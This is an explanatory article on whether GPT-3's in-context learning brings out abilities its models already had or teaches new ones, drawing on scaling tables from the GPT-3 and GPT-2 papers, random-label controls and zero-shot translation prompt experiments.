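# In-context learning: a capability newly elicited or newly acquired?

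## What it means for a capability to be elicited rather than acquired

In-context learning is a language model's improvement on a task when its input contains helpful material, such as a few solved examples, without any change to the model itself. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made it the centre of their case for GPT-3, OpenAI's new model. GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and unscramble words after seeing examples, typically ten to a hundred of them, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. The paper's title describes the model as a learner, but on a rival reading the examples mostly indicate which familiar task to perform, and smaller models already did the same thing weakly.

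Whether a capability is elicited or acquired affects how to interpret a model's test scores. If a better prompt can bring out an ability the model already has, a low score with a poor prompt is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

### Prediction, prompts and demonstrations

A GPT-style language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a longer passage, the software adds a likely token, feeds the lengthened text back in and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million, to compare sizes.

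Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the training procedure adjusts the model's weights on a very large amount of general text to make the word that actually comes next more probable. A base model is the model at the end of this stage, before any further tuning. Nobody sets translation as a goal during pretraining, but some web pages print a French phrase beside its English meaning, and predicting that text well takes some knowledge of both languages.

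Until GPT-3, the usual way to adapt a pretrained model to a particular task was fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Brown and colleagues wrote that this typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. Instruction tuning is a broader kind of fine-tuning that uses written requests across many tasks, with the aim of making the model follow such requests in general.

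Prompting leaves the weights alone. The prompt is the text that a user or experimenter gives to the model, which the model then continues, and a demonstration is a solved example of the task inside the prompt. Here is a shortened version of the prompt with which Brown and colleagues illustrate the method:

    Translate English to French:
    sea otter => loutre de mer
    peppermint => menthe poivrée
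    cheese =>

A model that has picked up the pattern will give a high probability to "fromage" as the next word. A prompt with several demonstrations, like this one, is called few-shot. A prompt with one demonstration is one-shot, and a prompt with only the instruction in the top line is zero-shot. The model's parameters don't change, so nothing it picks up lasts beyond the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares this to a loss of long-term memory.

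To elicit a capability is to get a model to show an ability it already has, whether by prompting, giving it tools or light training. A model acquires a capability when it gains an ability it lacked. In *The Prompt Report*, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) call the verb "learn" misleading for in-context learning, because a prompt may simply specify a task that the model already learned to solve from its training data. They keep the established term anyway, and apply it to written instructions as well as to examples.

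*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly distinguishes what a system has stored from the help it gets on a particular task. It defines "assistance" as a change in the task input that improves performance, or cuts the work needed, while the system's stored state stays fixed. By this definition, a demonstration is assistance whether it supplies a rule the model lacked or only points to one it already had.

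### Three questions inside "is it new?"

Someone who asks whether in-context learning was a new ability may want to know whether the demonstrations teach a task or merely identify it, whether smaller models already had the ability, or whether a jump in scores came from a new model or a new way of using existing models. People arguing about GPT-3 have often switched between these questions.

On teaching and identifying, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, supplied the terms that most later work uses. Task recognition is the use of demonstrations to identify a task already known from pretraining; some researchers call it task location. Task learning is the use of demonstrations to pick up a mapping from inputs to answers that was not known before. The distinction has an exact form. Suppose that the prompt holds K inputs x, each with its label y,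 and the model must label a new input. If only task recognition is at work, then

    p(y | x_new, (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_K, y_K))  =  p(y | x_new, {x_1, ..., x_K}, {y_1, ..., y_K})

The equation means that the prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. Film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, even when the labels are wrong. The equation does not hold for task learning, because a mapping that is absent from the weights can only come from the pairs.

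Some of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, separate a strict sense, in which the model must capture the correspondence between inputs and labels, from a broad sense that includes adapting to the kind of input, the set of possible labels and the format. They found that models can ignore the correspondence and rely on what they gained from pretraining, so little learning may take place in the strict sense, though it plainly does in the broad sense. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, even though the models rely on prior knowledge and on whatever examples the prompt contains. Even once the definitions are settled, it remains a factual question whether a model can perform a task whose rule pretraining never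 supplied. Min and colleagues suspected that it might fail to.

Theory offers some support for that suspicion. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a prompt with a limited number of examples can single out the right one. They describe this process as more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. But the proof assumes that the tasks are already in the mixture, which is close to the point in dispute. It shows that identification could account for in-context learning, but not how much of it identification accounts for in an actual model. From experiments in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu et al. (2025) concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training corpus but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

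Whether a smaller model "already had" an ability depends on what it means to have one. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* complains that the field began evaluating capabilities without examining the notion. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), part of a debate about reinforcement learning (training by reward), offers one workable definition, treating capability as the probability that a model with given weights solves a given problem within a fixed computing budget. Below a tiny threshold, the paper counts the problem as out of the model's reach. Above a second, much higher threshold, the model solves it reliably, and in between it succeeds occasionally. A small model that gets a problem right one time in fifty falls in this middle range, but a test that takes one answer per question would almost always mark it wrong. An ability that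 seems to appear with size may therefore have gone from occasional to reliable success. The GPT-3 results are at least compatible with this, since Brown and colleagues report fairly smooth gains with size on most tasks.

A model's score depends on both the model and how it is used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capability that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about a test configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks that require a series of actions. For some of these tasks, changing the elicitation method affected the results much more than changing the model version did. The method includes both the prompt and the harness, which is the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and tools during a test. A discontinuity, meaning a jump in measured progress well beyond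 what the earlier trend predicted, can therefore appear without any new training.

The three questions can have different answers, as two of GPT-3's results illustrate. CoQA tests question answering in conversation and is scored by F1, which runs to 100 and rewards overlap with the reference answer. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, reached 55. GPT-3 reached 81.5 with no demonstrations and 85.0 with several. About 26 points therefore appear to have come with the new model and 3.5 with the demonstrations, though this split is rough because the two models' results come from separate papers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. A solved question about one fact cannot supply the answer to an unrelated one, so the seven points that demonstrations added must have come from something else, such as a clearer indication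 of the answer's form. A smaller model still may not have known the same facts, because demonstrations can merely identify a task that draws on knowledge only the larger model has.

The opposite combination is also possible. Suppose someone invents a code today and a model from several years ago picks it up from demonstrations in a prompt. The model has learned something from the demonstrations, although the model itself is old and only this use of it is new.

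### The spectrum in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues left this question open. In the first footnote of their paper, they explain that they use "in-context learning" and the "-shot" terms to "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it reads the prompt or recognises patterns from training. In their section on limitations, they also say it is ambiguous what few-shot learning does.

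"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" places the possible explanations of few-shot performance on a spectrum. At one end, the training text contained demonstrations of exactly the sort that appear in the test. Further along, the model recognises a known task in an unfamiliar format, and then it adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely from nothing. The position may vary from task to task. The paper says that translation must clearly come from pretraining, although perhaps from text organised and written very differently from the test. It considers word-scrambling, in which the model must turn "alaok" back into "koala", and the use of made-up words especially likely to be learned on the spot.

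Translation almost certainly belongs at the pretraining end of the spectrum, because three lines of French cannot contain the French for "cheese". Placing made-up-word tasks at the other end is less certain. One prompt defines "to screeg" as to swing a sword at something, and GPT-3 answers with a sentence about two people who "screeghed at each other" and then went for ice cream. The meaning of the verb can only have come from the prompt, but the past-tense ending, the quarrel and the ice cream came from pretraining. Because a single short answer can draw on both sources, it is hard to assign a whole task to one point on the spectrum. Brown and colleagues add that even for people, it is unclear how much they learn from scratch and how much from earlier demonstrations.

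### Tests that can separate the views

The simplest test is to remove the demonstrations. If the score barely falls, as on TriviaQA, they cannot have contributed much to it. A large fall is harder to interpret, because an instruction alone may not make clear what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which would puzzle a person too because it doesn't specify the columns. Demonstrations supply some of this information, and a fall caused by its absence is little evidence of whether the model can do the task.

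A more direct test keeps the demonstrations but assigns their labels at random. The pairing of inputs and labels then carries no information, so any success above chance must come from recognizing the task. To isolate task learning, Pan and colleagues removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, drawing a new assignment for every test item. Models with only 350 million parameters did better than chance with random labels, but only much larger models made good use of the arbitrary numbers, letters and symbols.

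A model that matches "0" to negative reviews may have recognised sentiment, a concept it already knew, and learned only which symbol stands for which sentiment. Pan and colleagues concede that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

Giving small and large models the same prompt helps show whether an ability came with size. A small model's success is more informative than its failure, because a prompt that suits a large model may suit a small one badly. Running an old model with both an old and a new prompt shows how much of a jump in performance the method can account for. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has observed that models that fail when given a plain request and no tools often succeed with better elicitation, according to *Frontier Lag*.

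A control with random weights guards against a different mistake, crediting the model with knowledge that came from the prompt search. Many studies find their prompts by an automatic search over solved examples, and the search can itself learn from those examples. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, ran their search on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and on a copy with its weights reset to random values. With the prompts the search found, the reset copy still gave some correct answers, though it had not been trained on any text. Those answers can only have come from the search data, which may also have inflated the real model's score.

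The same worry arises when researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal values to find out what information they contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which even random features carried a good deal of usable information. It also describes a correction by Hewitt and Liang called selectivity, which is the classifier's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. The random-weights control is of little use for a prompt that somebody wrote by hand and never tuned.

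Finally, an experimenter can choose a task that cannot have been in the training data, though this is hard to do. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their benchmarks from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of the overlap in place. They flagged any test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored the model again on the rest. The check flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, though in most cases the score hardly changed. It flagged 25% of the items in the German-to-English translation set, and removing them changed the score by one or two points of BLEU (a 0 to 100 scale based on word overlap with reference translations). On inspection, none of the flagged items appeared in the training text as a German sentence paired with its English translation.

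A clean result of this kind shows that the model had not seen the particular answers, but not that the task was unfamiliar. For example, a model may already know how to translate without having seen the translations it is tested on. Separating elicitation from acquisition requires a task that is itself new and demonstrations that contain enough information to identify it. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) therefore defines each rule in advance, checks whether the examples in the prompt fit only that rule, and measures which parts of it the model recovers.

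*CL-bench* (2026) gives models long documents of new material, including entire fictional legal systems, and asks them to solve problems based on it. On its account, a model that succeeds has acquired new knowledge from the prompt but already had the ability to reason with it. For example, a model that correctly applies an imaginary statute learned the statute from the prompt but already knew how to read one.

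## Worked examples in the prompts of GPT-2 and the small GPT-3 models

Researchers put worked examples in prompts before GPT-3. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues used them to test whether GPT-2 had begun to translate. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. The prompt listed pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. They generated text by choosing the most probable token at each step, and took the first sentence as the translation. Radford and colleagues explain that they included the pairs to help the model infer that they wanted a translation, so they were relying on what was later called task recognition.

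### What GPT-2 could do with examples

GPT-2 scored low on the French and English test set from WMT-14, a 2014 translation competition. It reached 5 BLEU when translating into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution using an automatically built dictionary. Translating into English, it reached 11.5 BLEU, better than several earlier systems that had learned without paired translations, though the best such system scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to GPT-2's strong command of English. A model that recognises only some of the words in a French sentence can still build a plausible English sentence around them.

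Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 translated even this well, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from its training text. That text, WebText, was 40GB of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A language detector found only about 10MB of French in it, or one part in 4,000. Earlier work on translation without paired texts typically used about 500 times as much French.

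Some of the remaining French was accompanied by a translation. One page in WebText gives a French sentence and then its English meaning after the words "which translates as", and another remarks that "perfume" sounds better in French as "parfum". These passages demonstrate translation, though nobody wrote them as training examples. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform the tasks demonstrated in such passages, because doing so makes the next words easier to predict. On this view, the pairs in the prompt resemble a pattern in the pretraining text and so elicit an ability the model had already acquired, however weak.

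"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" also tested GPT-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. The prompt began with example questions and answers, which showed the model that the answers should be short. GPT-2 got 4.1% of the questions exactly right. The smallest model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than the 1.0% that comes from always giving the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where". On the 1% of questions where GPT-2 gave its answer the highest probability, it was right 63.1% of the time, so its correct answers were not lucky guesses. The examples could not have supplied these answers, so GPT-2 had already stored some facts, though not many.

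Radford and colleagues call all of these results "zero-shot" because they did not change the model's weights. By the definitions that became standard a year later, the translation and question-answering prompts were few-shot. Brown and colleagues note that the older label is ambiguous, and they cite the GPT-2 work as an earlier attempt at what they call in-context learning, with results far below those of fine-tuning. The scores reported in 2020 were therefore new, but prompting with demonstrations was not.

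The GPT-2 paper does not report translation scores without the example pairs, so it is hard to tell how much the pairs helped. It does make this kind of comparison for summarising news articles, although the cue there was an abbreviation, not a set of examples. With "TL;DR:" added after the article, GPT-2 averaged 21.4 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 15.0 without it. Picking three sentences from the article at random scored 21.0, and copying its first three sentences scored 31.6. The cue clearly changed what GPT-2 did, and six characters of text cannot have taught it to summarise, but the ability the cue brought out was barely better than choosing sentences at random.

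### The same prompts at eight sizes

GPT-2's results come from one set of prompts, so it is hard to separate what the model could do from how well the prompts suited it. The GPT-3 paper allows a better comparison because Brown and colleagues trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text, then tested each with zero, one and several demonstrations. This makes it possible to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the prompt.

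The table gives results for four of the tasks, with the number of demonstrations in each column heading. The translation scores are in BLEU, and the others are percentages of exactly correct answers. In the last task, which Brown and colleagues call symbol insertion, the model is given a word with a random punctuation mark or space between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and must write the original word.

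| Parameters | Romanian to English, 0 | Romanian to English, 64 | French to English, 0 | French to English, 64 | TriviaQA, 0 | TriviaQA, 64 | Symbol insertion, 0 | Symbol insertion, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.08 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 4.98 | 4.15 | 6.96 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 350 million | 2.71 | 20.7 | 2.53 | 25.5 | 7.61 | 16.3 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 760 million | 3.09 | 25.8 | 3.47 | 28.5 | 14.0 | 26.5 | 0.10 | 2.19 |
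| 1.3 billion | 3.15 | 29.2 | 3.13 | 31.1 | 19.7 | 32.1 | 0.00 | 4.18 |
| 2.7 billion | 16.3 | 33.1 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 31.3 | 42.3 | 0.05 | 6.61 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.34 | 34.8 | 15.1 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 51.6 | 0.42 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 20.2 | 37.0 | 21.8 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 57.5 | 0.89 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 19.9 | 39.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 8.26 | 67.2 |

The clearest case of elicitation is the 350-million-parameter model on Romanian translation. It scores 2.7 BLEU with no demonstrations, which is close to no translation at all, and 20.7 with 64 sentence pairs. A page or two of paired sentences cannot teach a language, and most of the gain came from the first pair, which alone raised the score to 15.4. The model must already have known enough Romanian to reach that score, but the prompt without demonstrations did not elicit that knowledge.

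Part of the gain may have come from a change in wording. Without demonstrations, Brown and colleagues used a question beginning "What is the English translation of". With demonstrations, they put an equals sign after each sentence, as Radford and colleagues had done. The table therefore combines the effects of the examples and the change in format. Either way, the prompt accounts for the difference, because the weights were the same.

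The 350-million-parameter model scored higher with 64 pairs in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter model did with the question alone, by 20.7 to 19.9 on Romanian and 25.5 to 21.2 on French. With the 64 pairs, the larger model's score on Romanian rose to 39.5, within half a point of the best published system, so its answers to the question alone had greatly understated its knowledge of Romanian.

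The columns without demonstrations also show how a prompt can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. On Romanian, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scores 29.2 with 64 pairs. Without demonstrations, the first four models, including this one, score about 3 or less and the 2.7-billion-parameter model scores 16.3, so translation seems to emerge between 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The scores without demonstrations are also erratic, with the 6.7-billion-parameter model falling back to 8.3. A larger model trained on the same text is unlikely to have known less Romanian. It was probably less inclined to treat the question as a request for a translation.

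The smallest model gained nothing from 64 Romanian pairs and scored only 5.0 with 64 French ones. The ability to translate into English, at a level these prompts could reveal, thus appeared between 125 and 350 million parameters. Translation from English into Romanian remained much weaker than the reverse. The 350-million-parameter model scored 5.9 into Romanian and 20.7 into English, and at 175 billion parameters the scores were 21.0 and 39.5. Brown and colleagues suggest that translation into Romanian may have suffered because GPT-3 splits text into tokens with a scheme designed for almost entirely English text. Still, a small model that does much better into English probably understands some of the foreign language and relies on its English for the rest, as GPT-2 seems to have done.

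TriviaQA shows nearly the opposite pattern. With 64 demonstrations, scores rise from 7.0% for the smallest model to 71.2% for the largest. The demonstrations help at every size, and they more than double the 350-million-parameter model's score, from 7.6% to 16.3%. But they do not make up for size. The 13-billion-parameter model scores 57.5% with 64 demonstrations, below the 64.3% that the largest model reaches with none. A trivia question is easy to recognise as a question, so a better prompt does less to bring out abilities a model already has, and no prompt can make a model produce a fact it never stored. Unlike the jump on Romanian, the steady rise on TriviaQA reflects something the small models lacked, which fits Brown and colleagues' suggestion that larger models absorb more knowledge.

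### When examples help and when they hurt

A third kind of task, LAMBADA, shows more exactly what demonstrations can supply. The model must predict the last word of a passage. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's errors were reasonable continuations of the passage but could not have been its final word. Nothing in the input indicated that the next word had to end the sentence. When they added a filter that blocked common words, such as those that usually continue a sentence, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 63.2%. The filter supplied the missing instruction more crudely than demonstrations would, without changing the model.

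Brown and colleagues supplied the same information with examples. They put fill-in-the-blank sentences in the prompt, each followed by the one missing word, and the largest model's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. These examples show only that the answer is a single word that completes the sentence, and contain no information about the test passages.

The smallest model instead fell from 42.7% with no examples to 22.0% with 15, and the 350-million-parameter model fell from 54.3% to 40.4%. A single example lowered the score at every size. A model has to interpret demonstrations in an unfamiliar format, and a small model may do worse with them than with plain text. The few-shot score understates what the small models could do on LAMBADA, while the score without demonstrations understates it on Romanian. A fair test of whether a small model lacked an ability therefore uses its best score over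 all the prompts anyone has tried, and even that is only a lower bound on what it could do.

### Different training text

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 11.5 BLEU translating French into English. The GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored 25.5 on the same test set. Both prompts listed sentence pairs joined by an equals sign. Because a model less than a quarter of the size scored more than twice as high, a direct comparison might seem to show that better prompting in 2020 revealed an ability that GPT-2 also had.

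The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the two families were trained on different text. OpenAI had removed Wikipedia and non-English pages from GPT-2's training data. For GPT-3 it dropped the English-only filter, and 7% of the words in the new mixture were in other languages. The mixture was mostly filtered pages from Common Crawl, a general archive of the web, along with a larger version of WebText, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. The filtered Common Crawl text alone came to 570GB, and each GPT-3 model was trained on a little under half of it, about six times the size of the original WebText. GPT-3 models of every size were therefore trained on far more French than the 10MB in GPT-2's data.

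Two smaller differences could also have added to the score, though neither is likely to matter as much as the French text. GPT-3's models could take in 2,048 tokens of prompt, twice as many as GPT-2, which left room for more pairs. When producing free text, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and chooses among them at the end, while Radford and colleagues took the single most probable token each time.

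CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, allows a rough check because GPT-2's prompt contained no separate demonstrations, only the document, the earlier questions and answers, and a cue for the next answer. GPT-2 scored 55. Without demonstrations, the GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored 55.0, and the one with 1.3 billion, slightly smaller than GPT-2, scored 65.3. The prompts were essentially the same kind, so of the 26 points that separate GPT-2 from the full GPT-3 on this test, around ten came from changes in training, and the rest came with greater size. The earlier questions and answers serve partly as demonstrations, but they were in the prompts for both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

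The results on Natural Questions are similar. GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly with examples in its prompt. With 64 examples, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model answered 4.5% and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 9.7%. Wikipedia is the obvious explanation, since the answers come from it. OpenAI removed Wikipedia from GPT-2's training text but trained each GPT-3 model on more than three passes through the English Wikipedia. The smallest GPT-2 and GPT-3 models have the same number of layers and the same layer width, but the GPT-3 model scored 1.7% and the GPT-2 model no more than 1.0%. These differences are small in absolute terms, but they favour GPT-3 at each comparable size.

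When a small model from 2020 beats GPT-2, the result is therefore evidence of better training data and provides little evidence about prompting. Measuring the effect of prompting on GPT-2 would require running GPT-2's own weights with different prompts. Results from the GPT-3 family can't establish what GPT-2 was capable of, but they do show that translating from demonstrations required far fewer than 175 billion parameters.

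The small GPT-3 models also had an unusually large amount of training text for their size. Every GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest and fewer than two for the largest. A shortage of training text is therefore unlikely to explain why a small model fails at a task.

### Weak abilities and missing ones

The small GPT-3 models, meaning those with up to 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2, could translate into English, except for the very smallest. They could also answer some trivia questions, with the largest of them reaching 32%, and could sometimes restore a word whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". With 100 demonstrations, accuracy on the rotated words rose from 0.7% to 9.3% for the 350-million-parameter model and from 0% to 14.5% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The full GPT-3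 did better on all of these tasks, but much smaller models could already do them to some degree. The average scores do not show whether the small models succeeded reliably on a few items or occasionally on many.

Removing inserted symbols is a more borderline case. With 100 demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter model got 0.28% right (28 words out of 10,000), while the largest got 67.2%. Scores climb steadily from 760 million parameters upward, so there is no size at which the ability clearly begins. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", because it can rarely do them without demonstrations and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, though they could not confirm that the puzzles were absent.

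The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Brown and colleagues used the same instruction for all five of their word puzzles, asking the model to unscramble the letters into a word. That instruction is misleading for a word with stray punctuation in it, since the letters are already in the right order. The largest model scored 8.3% on this puzzle with the instruction alone and 45.4% after one demonstration. The example may have taught it a new rule, or may only have corrected the misleading instruction. The results for small models are easier to interpret, because they failed almost every time even after 100 correct examples had made the task clear.

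No model in the family could reverse the letters of a word. The largest got 0.44% with 100 demonstrations, and some of those successes may have been palindromes such as "kayak", which a model gets right by copying. The examples make the rule clear, so the difficulty was not in recognising the task. One likely cause is that the models receive text as tokens averaging about 0.7 of a word, and must work out the spelling inside each token before they can reverse the word.

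The small models could do almost no arithmetic, but the largest could. With 50 demonstrations, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got 4.5% of two-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter model 55.5%, and the largest model 100%. Always answering 99 would be right 1% of the time. On three-digit addition the same three models scored 0.55%, 8.4% and 80.4%. Memorised sums do not explain the largest model's success. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in the test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was calculating.

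Even here the prompt made a difference. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% of two-digit additions right with one demonstration and 55.5% with 50, so it could evidently add better than its few-shot score indicated. The smaller models showed no sign of similar unused ability, and their best score on three-digit addition under any of the three conditions was below 2%. Only three kinds of prompt were tried, though, and others might have worked better.

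Small models also could not judge how two sentences relate. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. On the hardest round, with 50 demonstrations, the seven smaller models scored between 32.7% and 36.0%, and only the largest, at 40.2%, was clearly above chance. In WiC, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest model scored 49.4% on the official test, no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings without success.

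With no demonstrations, all eight models scored exactly 0% on WiC. Random guessing should get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero must reflect the prompt or the scoring rather than the ability. The score of 49.4% is more informative, because by then the model was answering in the right form and still getting about half of the answers wrong.

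## French-to-English translation with no examples in the prompt

Sentence pairs greatly raised the translation scores of the smaller GPT-3 models, but a prompt without any pairs might do as well if its wording made the task clear. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021). They concluded that GPT-3 is often not learning from its examples, and that the examples mainly help it locate a task it has already learned. A blogger had raised similar doubts about examples in arithmetic as soon as the GPT-3 paper appeared.

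### The fiftieth sum

In *GPT-3* (late May 2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that the OpenAI paper by Brown and colleagues had many graphs of performance against model size but only two of performance against the number of examples. One of the two is for SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. In that graph, nostalgebraist saw a gain from the first example and then "a pretty flat line". Brown and colleagues describe the same graph as a steady improvement up to 32 examples per test.

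The sharper objection was to the arithmetic tests, in which the prompt contained 50 solved problems. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-3 might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text and be applying it. The examples should then hardly matter, because the model knows only one arithmetic. Alternatively, GPT-3 might have a general ability to handle formal systems of any kind, including fake arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else. The examples would then matter a great deal, because they would show which system to use. But a language model with that ability would be remarkable, and nostalgebraist doubted that OpenAI's researchers meant to claim it.

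The blogger's best guess was that Brown and colleagues had separated knowing how to add from knowing that the prompt calls for addition, and thought the examples supplied only the second. Nostalgebraist complained that giving 50 sums makes little sense on this task-location reading either. The first 49 leave almost nothing for the fiftieth to rule out, only something like a trick system that agrees with addition 98% of the time, or ordinary addition in which "52" means 37.

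By a rough calculation, an ideal reader who has seen 49 ordinary sums learns little from a fiftieth. Suppose the reader begins 99% sure that the sums are ordinary and assigns the other 1% to a trick system that agrees with addition on 98% of sums. The reader is 99.626% sure after 49 ordinary sums and 99.634% sure after 50.

The argument shows that the later examples carry almost no information about which task is meant. This is awkward both for the view that they teach addition and for the view that they identify it, so the argument does not establish that the examples locate the task.

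GPT-3's scores make the puzzle harder. On four-digit addition, the largest model got 4.0% right with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with 50. The other 49 examples added slightly more than the first, though one sum is surely enough to identify addition. Two-digit multiplication looks more like what nostalgebraist would expect, with scores of 19.8%, 27.4% and 29.2% for the same numbers of examples. Brown and colleagues comment only that adaptation to the task, "or at the very least recognition of the task", seems important for getting the sums right.

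The weak point in the argument is probably its assumption that a model uses examples as an ideal reader would. Seeing many example sums may make a model more likely to answer with a bare number of the right length, even after the rule is obvious. The scoring counted only exact answers, so a correct sum in the wrong form was marked wrong. It is unclear whether this explains the gain on four-digit addition. The paper gives arithmetic scores only for zero, one and 50 examples.

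nostalgebraist found the invented-word test, in which GPT-3 must use a word it has just seen defined, far more remarkable than the sums. The blogger was puzzled that OpenAI had reported only about half a dozen attempts at it. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist withdrew some of its harsher remarks, including the claim that the paper was about as uninteresting as a paper on such models could be. The review stood by the criticism of "meta-learning", Brown and colleagues' term for a model's learning in pretraining how to pick up tasks later. The term had caused a lot of confusion, nostalgebraist wrote, and some newer evidence counted against it.

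### How OpenAI asked for a translation

Translation is a better test case than arithmetic because everyone agrees that the knowledge comes from pretraining. It is still unclear whether the model needs example sentence pairs in the prompt to use that knowledge.

The GPT-3 paper cannot settle this, because its prompt without examples was a question that opened with "Q:" and ended with "A:", while its prompts with examples used pairs joined by equals signs. The same problem affects LAMBADA, where only the prompts with examples use the fill-in-the-blank format.

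Where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI also tried several numbers of examples on the development set and used the best on the test set. This is a reasonable way to find out how well a model can do, but prompts without examples have no equivalent, so the tuning tilts the comparison further towards prompts with examples.

Reynolds and McDonell wrote two prompts that need no examples. The one they call "Simple Colon" consists of the names of the two languages:

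    French: [French sentence]
    English:

The other, "Master Translator", sets up a small scene:

    A French phrase is provided: [French sentence]
    The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:

Neither prompt explains how to translate or shows a translation. GPT-3's probabilities cover all the ways anybody might have continued the text, not just how one particular person would, so Reynolds and McDonell argue that a prompt should make the intended continuation the only plausible one. They report that after "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, the most likely failure is another French sentence, because nothing shows that the passage to be translated has ended. Adding a line break makes the English translation more likely, as does changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English". The label "English:" works better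 still, because text after that label is rarely in French.

### What the two models scored

Reynolds and McDonell ran their prompts on Babbage and Curie, two models available through OpenAI's paid API. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes, so the researchers inferred that Babbage was the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and Curie the one with 13 billion. The table gives BLEU scores on the WMT-14 French-to-English test set. The three rows marked "published" are OpenAI's own results for models of those sizes, and the other rows are from Reynolds and McDonell's runs.

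| Prompt | Examples | Babbage / 6.7 billion | Curie / 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, published | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's format, published | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's format, published | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple Colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
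| Simple Colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple Colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master Translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The published figures that Reynolds and McDonell quote differ slightly from those given earlier for the same models, such as 36.6 for the 13-billion-parameter model with 64 pairs. OpenAI scored its translations with two programs that split text into words differently, and the two sets of figures come from different programs.

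The colon prompt gives the most useful comparison because only the examples change. Adding ten solved translations to it raised Curie's BLEU score from 33.3 to 33.4 and Babbage's from 23.5 to 24.1. In OpenAI's format, adding ten examples raised each model's score by 9.2 points, but the wording changed as well.

Rewording alone had a larger effect on Curie than that. Replacing OpenAI's question with the two language labels raised Curie's score from 18.7 to 33.3 without any examples. That is about 12 points above the full GPT-3's 21.2, though Curie is less than a tenth of the size if Reynolds and McDonell inferred its size correctly.

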